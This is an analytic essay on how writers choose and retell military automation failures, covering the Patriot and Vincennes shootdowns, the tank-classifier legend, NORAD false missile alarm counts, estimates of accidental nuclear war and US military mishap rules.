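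Estimates of deaths are closer to the subject of military accidents. Lichtenstein, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked students and members of a civic group about 41 causes of death in the United States. Participants compared causes in pairs and estimated the yearly deaths from each, given the true figure for one cause. They overestimated rare causes, underestimated common ones, and also overestimated dramatic ones. They thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, which killed about 15 times as many, and that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many.

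In *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979), Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic then counted the deaths reported in two local newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts. Both papers carried far more stories about accidents than about disease. They also carried about three times as many stories about homicide as about disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. These distortions resembled those in people's estimates. This could be because newspapers mislead their readers, or because editors and readers are drawn to the same dramatic events.

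Guesswork, rather than drama, may explain part of the pattern in the estimates. Someone who is unsure of a number and guesses towards the middle of the range will overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones. In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (2005), Ralph Hertwig, Thorsten Pachur and Stephanie Kurzenhäuser tested four explanations of how people compare risks. The two that did best, almost equally well, were that people guess towards the middle and that they count the cases they can recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances. Few people know anyone involved in a military automation failure, so their estimates must rest mostly on what they read or watch.

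News coverage can also mislead readers about trends. Toni van der Meer and colleagues (2019), in *Mediatization and the Disproportionate Attention to Negative News*, found that fatal air accidents became rarer between 1991 and 2015, while news attention per accident rose. If the number of accidents halved and each one got three times the coverage, total coverage would rise by half, and a reader who judged safety by the news would think flying had become more dangerous. The same could happen with military AI, where interest is growing quickly, but there seems to be no comparable study.

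The experiments on judgment mostly tested students or members of the public, who answered within minutes. Someone writing a report on military automation has months and can look things up. Specialists may well overestimate how common easily recalled events are too, but they also choose their examples for other reasons.

### The incidents that eight works rely on

A small tally of eight works on the risks of military automation gives some idea of how narrow the specialists' choice of cases is. It lists the military incidents on which each work mainly builds its argument, leaving out passing mentions and civilian accidents.

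Four of the works are by now familiar: *Machine Failing*, the Brookings article on errors in military AI, Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide*, and *Patriot Wars* (2017), which John Hawley wrote for CNAS. The others are:

- Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, compares weapons that need a person's approval for each engagement with weapons that do not.
- UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) is a paper on accidents from the United Nations' disarmament research institute.
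- Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, examine how much control people really have over air defence systems.
- Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, deal with people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems.

| Work | Main military incidents |
|---|---|
| Scharre | Soviet alarm, 1983; Patriot, 2003 |
| UNIDIR | None by name |
| Hawley | Patriot, 2003 |
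| Bode and Watts | Vincennes, 1988; Patriot, 2003; Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, 2014; Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020 |
| Brookings | Patriot, 2003 |
| Kahn and colleagues | Vincennes, 1988; Patriot, 2003 |
| *Machine Failing* | Vincennes, 1988; Patriot, 2003; USS John McCain, 2017 |
| Small Wars Journal | Patriot, 2003 |

Seven of the eight works rely on the Patriot losses of 2003 and three on the Vincennes. No other incident appears more than once. The tally is only an illustration, since a different choice of works would give different numbers. Including Kania's article, for instance, would add one each to the counts for the Patriot, the Vincennes and the Soviet alarm. A tally of books on nuclear war would probably put the false missile warnings at the top. Deciding what counts as a main incident also takes some judgment, so a second reader might add one or two.

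The number of deaths does not explain the ranking. The Patriot losses of 2003 killed three people. The same system's failure at Dhahran in 1991 killed 28 and has a much clearer technical cause, but of the eight, only *Machine Failing* makes much use of it, and only as a short illustration. Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014, had 298 people on board, more than the airliner the Vincennes shot down, but it is a main case only in Bode and Watts.

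Some of this reflects a sensible choice based on relevance rather than salience. Most of these writers are worried about machines that choose targets, so the 2003 shootdowns are a closer match than Dhahran, where the machine missed a target.

Access to documents and witnesses probably matters just as much, and it was a reason Ding left out foreign cases. Six of the eight works are American, and the most used incidents are American ones with public investigation reports. Outsiders know much less about what the crews that shot down the airliners over Ukraine and Iran saw on their screens.

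Where military records are lacking, writers turn to civilian accidents. Scharre uses the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the losses of two space shuttles and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Kahn and colleagues also use the Air France crash, along with Tesla's Autopilot and the Boeing 737 Max. Investigators in these industries publish more, so the cases are useful for explaining how people and machines fail together, but they don't show how often military systems fail.

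Specialists also rely on one another. Hawley wrote one of the eight works, Scharre thanks him for comments and cites correspondence with him, and Ding interviewed him. Scharre quotes two sentences about Patriot crews' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" from an article Hawley published in 2011, and Kahn and colleagues quote the same two. It makes sense to consult Hawley, who may know more than anyone else about how soldiers work with Patriot. But seven works that use the Patriot losses are not seven independent judgments that those losses are typical, or even that they happened for the reasons usually given.

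### How details change in the retelling

Accounts of the same incident differ, and each version tends to fit the writer's argument. Kania says Aegis made the mistake in the Vincennes shootdown, and uses the case to warn about machines. Ding says the crew had accurate data, and uses it to warn about how the military buys software. Kahn and colleagues say Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew did not take this in, and use it to warn that people can trust a machine too little. Ding's version is the closest to what the Navy's investigators reported. Accurate altitude readings are evidence that an aircraft is an airliner, but they don't identify it as one.

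Accounts of the F/A-18 pilot's death in 2003 have become simpler over time. Kahn and colleagues count it as a case of Patriot misidentifying an aircraft. Scharre gives a more detailed account, in which the operator responded to a ghost track by bringing the battery to "ready", apparently unaware or forgetting that it would then fire because it was in automatic mode. Army investigators could not explain why the interceptor hit the F/A-18, though it may have locked on to the nearest thing it found. If so, the system never misidentified the aircraft, and a fix for misidentification would not have prevented the death. The event is still an automation failure because the system's output was wrong.

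The numbers also change in the retelling. Scharre gives two friendly-fire shootdowns in 11 Patriot engagements, or 18%, while Ding gives three incidents in 12, which he takes from a later book by Scharre. The extra incident is presumably the F-16's attack on a Patriot battery, which would add one to both the incidents and the engagements.

These differences suggest that the Patriot losses are also retold so often because people who disagree with one another can use them to support different arguments. The losses involved poor identification equipment, a false track, an inexperienced crew, a confusing mode setting and a flaw that testers already knew about. Scharre uses the losses to argue that accidents are inevitable in complex systems, Kahn and colleagues to argue that an army's training can teach soldiers to trust a machine too much, and Ding to argue against leaving software design to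 contractors.

### The tank classifier, a story without an event

UNIDIR names no military automation incident, but it uses a story with a military setting. It asks whether designers could train a system to recognise tanks in images without accidentally training it to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. A footnote calls the underlying story "possibly apocryphal".

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, told a story in which the US Army wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, then trained the network on half of them and tested it on the other half. It got every one right. The Pentagon then ran its own tests, and the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the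 network had learned to recognise the weather.

Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, looked for the original event and collected the versions he found in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The earliest dates from 1992. The versions disagree about nearly everything:

- The network was looking for camouflaged tanks, or telling American tanks from Russian ones, or telling real tanks from plywood copies.
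- It had learned to detect clouds, the angle of the shadows, the trees, or a difference in how somebody had developed two rolls of film.
- The researchers found out because the Pentagon complained, or because a demonstration for the military failed, or because the network reported a tank that was completely hidden behind a sand dune.

The versions differ even on which pictures were sunny. In the 1992 version, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, the tanks were in the sunny ones. At most one of these accounts can be accurate, and people who retell the story usually give no source.

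*Detecting Tanks* (2015), a blog post on the same question, describes how some retellings stopped calling the story a legend. The Dreyfus paper called it a "legend", but a book that Hubert Dreyfus published the same year repeated it almost word for word without "the legend of". A computing textbook from 2003 presents it as a real US military project. Other writers still warn that the story may not be true, and one calls it an urban myth in the sentence before he tells it.

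The blog post gives three reasons to doubt the story. Even the early versions are hedged, although the event would then have been recent. The story lets its audience feel cleverer than the experts. And nobody who worked on the project has ever come forward, although many people must have worked on projects like it. A 2017 correction weakens the first reason. A reader had found a 1964 paper on the subject by Kanal and Randall, so the event could have been much older than first assumed and people's memories of it much vaguer.

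Branwen concludes that the story as usually told is an urban legend. He thinks it probably began in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speculative question about some early research at a conference. The researchers had assembled their set of pictures in a way that avoided the problem. If Branwen is right, people turned a question about whether something might have gone wrong into a report that something had. That explanation is more plausible than a real failure that left no record, though it is hard to prove that something never happened.

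A newer story, in which a network learned to tell wolves from dogs from the snow in the picture, has changed in a similar way. Branwen traced a 2017 retelling, which presented the failure as an accident, to a 2016 paper by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues. They had trained the bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice what was wrong with it.

Yudkowsky defends the tank story on the grounds that it illustrates a fundamental problem whether or not it happened. The problem is real. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, and the networks often did worse on images from other hospitals. They could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from, which can be a clue to how likely the patient is to have pneumonia. Branwen agrees that such bias exists, but thinks the tank story exaggerates it and that writers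 should use real examples.

He is right about the examples. The tank story would explain how a network can learn the wrong thing just as well if it began with "imagine that". But it is not evidence that the military once built such a system, and readers who are not told that it is a legend will take it as evidence. UNIDIR handles this well by putting the tanks in a hypothetical question and the doubt in a footnote.

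Official records establish that the famous military cases happened, so none of them is a legend in this sense. But the tank story shows that people can retell a story for decades even if it isn't true. How often people repeat a story is therefore no evidence that it happened, or that similar events are common.

### Twenty-eight air defence systems and four failures

Unlike most writers on the subject, Bode and Watts catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems from around the world before turning to the failures. At least 89 militaries use systems of this kind, which identify and track aircraft or missiles and can shoot them down. Bode and Watts then studied four systems in depth, choosing them because they had been involved in shooting down civilian or friendly aircraft. The incidents were the Vincennes shootdown, the Patriot losses and the two airliners shot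 down over Ukraine and Iran.

Bode and Watts conclude from the four cases that human control over air defence has sometimes become "meaningless". Operators used to control the weapon, but now they mostly supervise it. They have little time, and the system is too complex for them to check its decisions. Bode and Watts argue that militaries have come to accept this as normal without openly deciding to, and that this undermines attempts to agree on rules for autonomous weapons.

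The catalogue is good evidence that automated features are widespread in air defence, and the four cases are good evidence that an operator can be formally in charge and still unable to prevent a disaster. Showing that this has become normal would require evidence about what operators do on an ordinary day with a system that has not shot down the wrong aircraft, which a list of features cannot provide. Bode and Watts seem aware of this gap, because their first recommendation is that states should open their current practices to scrutiny.

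Dividing four by 28 would give 14%, but that would not be a failure rate either, because it is a share of system types and does not account for how many units of each type exist or how long crews have operated them. The 28 are a selection, not a complete list. The other 24 may also have fired at the wrong target, in incidents that were kept secret or did no harm.

Even so, the catalogue shows what the four cases were drawn from. Most writing on military automation omits the systems that did not fail.

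### Choosing cases by their outcome

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether it is acceptable to study only cases with the outcome one wants to explain. Barbara Geddes argued against it in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Some scholars had noticed that the governments of fast-growing countries such as South Korea and Taiwan repressed trade unions, and had inferred that repression helped growth. Geddes looked at a much wider range of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, and found little sign of a connection, as many governments had repressed unions without getting any growth.

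The same reasoning applies to accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a military has 100 software systems, of which it built 90 by the waterfall method and 10 by a more flexible one. Suppose also that the method makes no difference, and that a tenth of each group has a serious accident. There are then nine accidents with waterfall systems and one with a flexible system. A researcher who picks three of the ten accidents at random has this chance of finding the waterfall method behind all three:

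(9 ÷ 10) × (8 ÷ 9) × (7 ÷ 8) = 0.7

So the researcher would find a perfect pattern 70% of the time even though the method had no effect on safety. Ding's three accidents all involved waterfall software, but on their own they are weak evidence that the method makes accidents more likely. He points out that his cases differ in contractor, military branch and type of hazard, which makes it less likely that he has found a quirk of one company or service. That variety doesn't solve Geddes's problem, because all three cases are still accidents.

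A good reply is that people choose extreme cases for a different purpose. *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) includes the extreme case among the legitimate choices, mainly as a way to explore a subject and find possible causes. An engineer who wants to know how a battery can fire at a friendly aircraft has to look at one that did. Seawright and Gerring add that the researcher should keep the whole range of cases in view, to show what the extreme case is extreme compared with. They object to a set of cases taken only from one end of the range without that comparison.

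Much of Ding's evidence is the kind that this reply defends. Besides observing that the Vincennes had waterfall software, he traces a particular difficulty on the day to the decision to leave out an indicator that an engineer had asked for. That account would be no more or less convincing if the other 99 systems in the example had never had an accident. He also chose accidents that other scholars had already used to illustrate rival theories, which is a fair way to test whose explanation fits them best.

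Geddes is right that finding out how often automation fails, or whether some feature makes failure more likely, requires studying systems that did not fail. Her critics are right that accidents alone can show how a failure happened, or that it can happen at all. Accidents can also refute a claim that all accidents share some cause. Dhahran, for example, refutes the claim that accidents with complex weapons always come from faults that nobody could have foreseen.

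Writers on military automation often start with the second kind of question and end with an answer to the first. Scharre is unusually careful about this. He argues from the Patriot losses that failures in complex systems are inevitable given enough time, but he also says they may be rare and that nobody can predict their rate accurately in advance. Failures can be inevitable whether they happen once in ten engagements or once in ten million, so a commander who knows only that a weapon will eventually fail can't judge whether to use it.

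The catalogue in Bode and Watts would allow a better test, at least for air defence. They say operators need three things for meaningful control: to understand how the system picks targets, to understand the situation, and to be able to question the machine's judgment. Someone could choose a few of the 24 other systems at random and check whether their operators have these. If the operators do, that would be good evidence that losing them leads to shootdowns. If the operators mostly do not, the four famous failures happened under ordinary conditions, and something else must explain why those crews fired and the others did not.

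## Warning centre logs and counts of nuclear close calls

Missile warning is one of the few kinds of military automation for which officials have published figures on routine operation as well as failures. Whenever US sensors detected a possible missile, officers at the main command posts held a conference call to judge it, and they counted these calls. Hart and Goldwater printed the counts for January 1979 to June 1980, a period that includes two of the famous cases.

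### Three levels of conference

The US system used infrared satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine, then ground radars to track the missile itself. Few things other than a missile produce both signals, so officers could check one against the other. The sensors had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also picked up natural events that looked like launches. Hart and Goldwater called the balance between missing a launch and swamping officers with irrelevant data "a continuing problem".

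Officers could respond at three levels:

- A missile display conference linked the duty officers at NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's alternate command centre. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America.
- A threat assessment conference followed if he thought a threat was possible. It brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and set off measures to protect US forces, such as getting aircraft ready to take off.
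- A missile attack conference followed if the threat persisted, and brought in the president.

All of this had to happen within a missile's flight time. In her Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh (1985) put that time at 25 to 30 minutes for a land-based missile and 9 to 12 minutes for a submarine-launched one. She calculated that if the president waited for both kinds of sensor to report a submarine-launched missile, he might have no time left to decide.

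### What the conference counts include

In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 to evaluate possible threats. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine ones and 69 to evaluate possible threats. Over those 18 months they also held four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences.

The 78 and 69 possible threats add up to 147, or about eight a month. If each of the four threat assessment conferences began with one of these, about one possible threat in 37 led to a conference, and the duty officers handled the other 143 themselves.

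The 1,544 and 2,159 routine conferences total 3,703, but not all of them were failures, since a satellite that detects a real Soviet missile test is working as designed. Hart and Goldwater explain that officers called the conferences because a sensor had detected a real physical event or because someone had changed a sensor's position or settings. Many of the events were foreign missile launches, which NORAD routinely assessed in this way, according to *Defensive Watch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985). Marsh adds that NORAD did so even when intelligence had given notice of a test, because a live launch let it check its own system.

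Routine conferences rose from about four a day in 1979 to about 12 a day in early 1980, but nobody has suggested that the system's reliability fell by a similar factor. According to Marsh, display conferences became more frequent in these years because operators had to calibrate and test new, more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had revised the criteria for holding a conference.

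Some of the 147 possible threats may have been real missiles whose target was unclear for the first few minutes, so the figure is not a count of failures either. It also leaves out failures that ended before anyone could call a conference. On 28 May 1980 a display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and officers recognised the error at once. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to Carter from his defense secretary, traces this error to the same piece of equipment that caused the alarms of 3 and 6 June.

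Later writers have used the figures to support opposite conclusions. *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, a newspaper article by Phillips from soon after the Senate report, argued that the warning system was unreliable and called the number of discussions "strikingly large". Phillips reported the 3,703 conferences correctly and kept the word "routine", but she attributed them to changes to the sensors and left out the real launches. She also reported 148 possible threats instead of 147, and five threat assessment conferences instead of four. Her fifth was the alarm of 6 June, which went no further than a missile display conference.

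Decades later a writer for Warrior Maven, a military news site, cited the same report as evidence that claims of a near miss were "greatly exaggerated", noting that officers had never convened a missile attack conference. That is a fair point about how far the alarms escalated, but it does not show how often they happened.

### Four threat assessment conferences, two of them famous

Hart and Goldwater list all four threat assessment conferences on one page, with dates and causes.

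| Date | What the system reported | What was there | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A submarine missile launched off Oregon | An old rocket body about to fall out of orbit | A call that woke Odom at four in the morning |
| 9 November 1979 | More than 200 submarine missiles | Test data | Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off |
| 15 March 1980 | A missile that might reach Alaska, Canada or Oregon | Soviet training launches | Bomber command changed its readiness; the president's airborne command post began to roll |
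| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | A faulty chip | Bomber crews started engines; the Pacific airborne command post took off |

The March conference is probably the least familiar. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the launches, from the Kuril Islands north of Japan, were not unusual. But the "fan" of one missile, the area where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference began at 9:32 p.m. on 14 March in Washington (15 March GMT), two minutes after Strategic Air Command had changed its readiness. It ended five minutes later, when officers had established that the missiles had landed on Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom thought the duty officers might have managed without the conference, but he considered it prudent from what he heard on the line.

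Accounts differ even on this short episode, with Odom describing two missiles and Hart and Goldwater four. It is also hard to classify. The October, November and June alarms were automation failures, because the system reported missiles that did not exist. In March the missiles were real and the sensors found them. Only the early estimate of where one might land was alarming, and the duty officers had to sort out "anomalies" in the displays. Whether the estimate counts as a wrong output depends on how accurate a prediction should be in the first minutes of a flight.

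Only the November and June alarms became famous. In 1985 *Defensive Watch* referred to "several highly publicized false alarms" and described those two. UPI's 2019 account of the November alarm goes directly from it to the chip failures of May and June 1980. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report from the think tank Chatham House, lists both alarms among 13 cases of near nuclear use, but omits the October and March conferences.

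Secrecy can't fully explain this, because the Senate printed all four in the same public document. One likely reason is that some were described in much more detail than others. Hart and Goldwater were investigating the June alarms and gave them several pages, but they gave the October and March alarms a sentence or two each. Phillips noticed at the time that the public had no information about what US forces did on either occasion. A journalist in 1980 could have reported the October alarm, but had nothing as vivid as Odom's account of the call.

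Publicity at the time must also have helped. Newspapers covered the November alarm, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter of the "tremendous danger" of the error. The famous alarms also make better stories. In each, a computer falsely reported a large attack, and the 1980 alarm was caused by a part that *Defensive Watch* priced at 46 cents. The October alarm involved a single missile, and the March one involved real missiles.

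The seriousness of the response is a weaker explanation, because in both March and June the president's airborne command post began to roll and Strategic Air Command changed its readiness. The November and June alarms had the detail, the publicity and the better story, and four cases are too few to separate these reasons. The government had not sought attention for the June alarms. The defense secretary told Carter that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" but would pursue the repairs "with a minimum of publicity".

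### Faults that nobody recorded

Most of the conferences began with something a sensor had detected. Hart and Goldwater treat false data from computers and communications equipment as a separate problem. They write that this happened "with some frequency", but that nobody recorded it before June 1980. NORAD spokesmen told them it might happen two or three times a year.

That estimate must rest mostly on memory, and people easily forget faults that came to nothing. A memorandum among Brzezinski's papers describes one such fault, which occurred on 6 March, in a year the memorandum does not make clear, during a test of NORAD's new computers. A mistake by an operator in the United States led staff at a satellite ground station in Australia to set a switch wrongly, and the station transmitted test data as real data. The test team spotted the error, the duty officers held a display conference,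 and nobody outside the command centres took any action. The fault resembles the one of November 1979, but it had no consequences and is almost unknown.

It is also unclear what NORAD was counting. The false displays of 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980 came from one chip. They would be one fault in a count of failed parts but at least three in a count of false missile displays, and the displays on 3 and 6 June came and went several times. Two or three faults a year could therefore mean many more wrong outputs.

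### Counts after June 1980

Marsh obtained NORAD's conference figures for 1977 to 1983. Her numbers for 1979 match the Senate report's.

| Year | Routine | Possible threat | Threat assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Conferences on possible threats became about six times as common over the seven years, while threat assessment conferences stopped after 1980. The table also lists two threat assessment conferences from 1978, before the Senate's count began, which are even less well known than those of October 1979 and March 1980.

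The zeros after 1980 may mean that the system improved, since NORAD had changed the format of its test messages and begun checking what it sent to the other command posts. But the rules for holding a conference also changed. The National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, a talking paper by the Joint Chiefs' staff, notes that the Joint Chiefs redefined the conferences after 6 June. Marsh writes that by 1985 NORAD's commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site did not confirm a launch, which he had not done in earlier years. An alarm like the one on 3 June 1980 might therefore have stayed at the lowest level in 1983, even if the fault had been just as bad.

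This also weakens two reassuring statements from 1985. Marsh wrote that no false alarms had occurred since 1980, but she counted a false alarm only if it led to a threat assessment conference, so her statement repeats the zeros in her table. *Defensive Watch* claimed that NORAD's computers had performed "flawlessly" since a test in November 1980. It gave no figures, and a six-second fault like that of 28 May would not appear in Marsh's table. Testing either claim would require a record of all false displays, including those nobody reacted to. There seems to be no public record of this kind, and no comparable conference counts for the years after 1983 or for the Soviet system.

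Marsh also explains why a threat assessment conference did not have to mean that something was wrong with the people involved. She writes that in every false alarm the sensor site's own display showed no sign of a launch. That cannot be right for October 1979, when the false report came from the radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, or for March 1980, when the launches were real. Checking with the site would have stopped the June alarm but might not have stopped the October one.

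### Estimating the chance of war from false alarms

Estimating the probability of accidental war from a log of alarms requires knowing how often alarms happen and how likely each is to lead to a launch. Marsh tried to calculate both. She counted six false alarms in six years, or one a year. If the United States were willing to launch based on one kind of sensor, a single false alarm could start a war, provided it lasted long enough to convince the president. The expected wait for an accidental war could then be as short as a year.

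US policy at the time, as she describes it, required both kinds of sensor to report an attack. An accidental war would then need two false alarms that overlapped for at least three minutes, the minimum time she allowed for carrying out a launch order. With a flight time of 30 minutes, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. If alarms come at random, once a year on average, the chance of that is about

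27 ÷ (365 × 24 × 60) ≈ 0.00005

which gives an expected wait of roughly 19,500 years. For a submarine's missile she used nine minutes, and the same arithmetic gives about 58,400 years. Marsh considered these estimates cautious, because the two false alarms would also have to come from different kinds of sensor and agree roughly on where the missiles were going.

But the calculation treats false alarms as independent, and those of 1980 were not. If equipment faults came at random 2.5 times a year, in line with NORAD's estimate, only about one ten-day period in 20,000 would contain three or more. Three came between 28 May and 6 June because the same chip kept failing. The two kinds of sensor were not fully separate either. The satellites sent their data straight to all four command posts, but the radars that watched for land-based missiles reported only to NORAD, which passed on the results.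 A fault in NORAD's computers could therefore give the other three posts false radar confirmation of an attack, but not false satellite data.

The result also depends on what counts as a false alarm. Marsh criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey that used the number of conferences on possible threats. There were 956 of these from 1978 to 1983 and only six threat assessment conferences, so the choice changes the alarm rate by a factor of about 160. She also objected to a model by Bereanu in which a false warning automatically triggers a launch and the other side then launches too. That model leaves out the officers, who ended every alarm in the log.

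### How close the close calls were

Lewis and colleagues instead studied 13 individual cases, from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to the standoff between India and Pakistan in 2001–2002. They chose cases in which a state contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgment or misperception. They excluded nuclear weapons accidents and the Berlin crisis of 1961, which they thought deliberate strategy had driven. Warning systems raised the alarm in only four of the 13 cases: the two NORAD cases, the Soviet alarm of 1983 and a Norwegian research rocket that worried Russia in 1995. A fifth false warning, in November 1962, came through espionage.

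They conclude that the world has been lucky, that individuals have often prevented disaster by disobeying protocol, and that the probability of inadvertent use is higher than widely believed. *“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) disagrees. According to an abstract of the article, Tertrais examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge had, with rare exceptions, been prudent. He judged that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

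The NORAD alarms fit Tertrais's view better. Officers in 1979 and 1980 compared the displays with the sensors and followed their procedures, and nobody had to disobey an order to prevent a launch. The alarms also probably do not meet the criterion in *Too Close for Comfort*, since no conference reached the level at which a president would consider using nuclear weapons. If they do meet it, the conferences of October 1979 and March 1980 seem to belong on the list too. Petrov's decision in 1983 is better evidence for luck, because he had less to check the warning against.

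Lewis and colleagues have a good answer to the charge that they exaggerate. They say the known cases may be only the visible part of "a much larger iceberg", and that openness makes the United States and Britain look more accident-prone than states that reveal less. Tertrais's longer list doesn't meet this objection, because he too could only examine incidents that had become public. Bennett, a political scientist, accepts that the known close calls are biased and incomplete but thinks a fuller list could help set a lower bound on nuclear risks. Such a list could certainly set a lower bound on the number of close calls, but a lower bound on the risk of war would also need a minimum probability that a close call ends in war.

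The two sides also disagree less about risk than their conclusions suggest. Tertrais's argument concerns only probability, while Lewis and colleagues define risk as probability multiplied by consequence. By their definition, the risk of nuclear war could be high even if every incident was as far from war as Tertrais thinks.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 scenarios intended to cover every route to nuclear war. In the two main groups, a state either strikes first on purpose or launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. The second group includes false alarms from warning systems, misread military exercises and accidental detonations. The paper also lists 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war, perhaps the largest such collection at the time.

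They then declined to calculate a probability, because experts disagree about how close the incidents came and any figure would involve "considerable guesswork". In one of their examples, from 1962, US ships forced a Soviet submarine towards the surface with depth charges. In some accounts the commander ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In others, Arkhipov calmed the commander down and the submarine was never close to firing.

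We can infer little from the number of incidents about how dangerous each one was. Suppose that each of the 60 had the same, independent chance of ending in nuclear war. If that chance was 5%, all 60 would pass without war about 5% of the time, so a figure that high looks unlikely. At 1%, all 60 would pass safely 55% of the time, and at one in 10,000 they almost always would. The record therefore fits a chance of 1% about as well as one a hundred times smaller. Even the case against 5% is weaker than it looks, because after a large nuclear war there might be nobody left to compile lists of close calls.

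The conference logs could narrow this down a little, because they record how many alarms got past each safeguard. Of the 999 possible threats from 1977 to 1983, six led to a threat assessment conference, which gives a fairly good measure of how often duty officers stopped an alarm. None of the six led to a missile attack conference, but six cases are too few to show how reliable the next safeguard is. If each had had a 30% chance of reaching the president, there would still have been about a 12% chance that none did.

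## Accident and friendly-fire statistics

The safety centres of the US services record accidents, which they call mishaps, whereas warning centres recorded alarms. For aircraft, the safety centres also know how many hours the fleet flew, so they can calculate an accident rate. The Air Force and the Army each run a centre, and the Navy's also covers the Marine Corps. The centres' figures are good evidence of how often military aircraft crash, but much weaker evidence of how often automation is the cause.

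### What counts as a mishap

Under the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), which the Pentagon amended in 2019, an event is a mishap only if it causes death, injury, illness or damage to property, and only if nobody intended that outcome. An event that does no harm is at most a near miss, and each service has its own guidance for those. Officials put every mishap in a class according to its worst effect:

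- Class A covers a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft, or damage above the highest cost threshold.
- Class B covers a permanent partial disability, three or more people in hospital, or damage above a lower threshold.
- Class C covers an injury that keeps someone off work for at least a day, or damage above a lower threshold still.
- Class D, and Class E in the Navy's scheme, cover smaller injuries and costs.

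The Pentagon has raised the cost thresholds as equipment has become more expensive. The Department of Defense's *Revision to Cost Thresholds for Accident Severity Classification* (2009) records that the Class A threshold rose from $500,000 to $1 million in 1989 and to $2 million in October 2009. Naval Safety Command now lists it as $2.5 million.

| Class | Before October 2009 | From October 2009 | Now |
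|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| B | $200,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| C | $20,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |

When the dollar threshold for an accident class stays fixed, more accidents meet it every year because the same damage costs more to repair. Raising the threshold moves some of them to a lower class. An accident with a repair bill of $1.5 million was Class A in September 2009 and Class B a month later. The Pentagon had promised to cut mishap rates by 75% between 2002 and 2012, so it told the services to recalculate their 2002 rates with the new thresholds. Counts of deaths and destroyed aircraft are more reliable for comparisons over long periods because the change did not affect them.

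The standard measure is the number of Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours:

rate = Class A mishaps ÷ flight hours × 100,000

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force's large drones had 13 Class A mishaps in about fiscal 2011 and a rate of 3.8 per 100,000 flight hours, which implies roughly 340,000 hours in the air. The Air Force leaves damage to aircraft on the ground out of the rate but includes it in some totals, so a total and a rate for the same year may not cover the same accidents.

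### The famous cases under these rules

Most of the seven famous cases happened before the current rules. Under those rules, the four false warnings of missile attack would not be mishaps, because they hurt nobody. The missed interception at Dhahran would not be one either, because the rules exempt damage or injury by "direct action of an enemy". An enemy missile killed the 28 soldiers, regardless of the Patriot's clock error. The same exemption would cover the deaths of six soldiers at Port Shuaiba in 2026, after radar failed to detect a drone.

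The exemption does not cover suspected friendly fire, so the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 would count. The Vincennes is harder to place. Its crew intended to destroy the aircraft they fired on but did not intend to destroy an airliner, and the rule about intended outcomes could be read either way. Accident statistics under these rules would include one or perhaps two of the seven famous cases.

The exemption for enemy action also covers manoeuvres in response to a "perceived" threat. If an aircraft's automatic sensor warns of a missile that does not exist, and the pilot dies in a crash while trying to dodge it, the rules seem to class the crash with combat losses, even though the sensor caused it.

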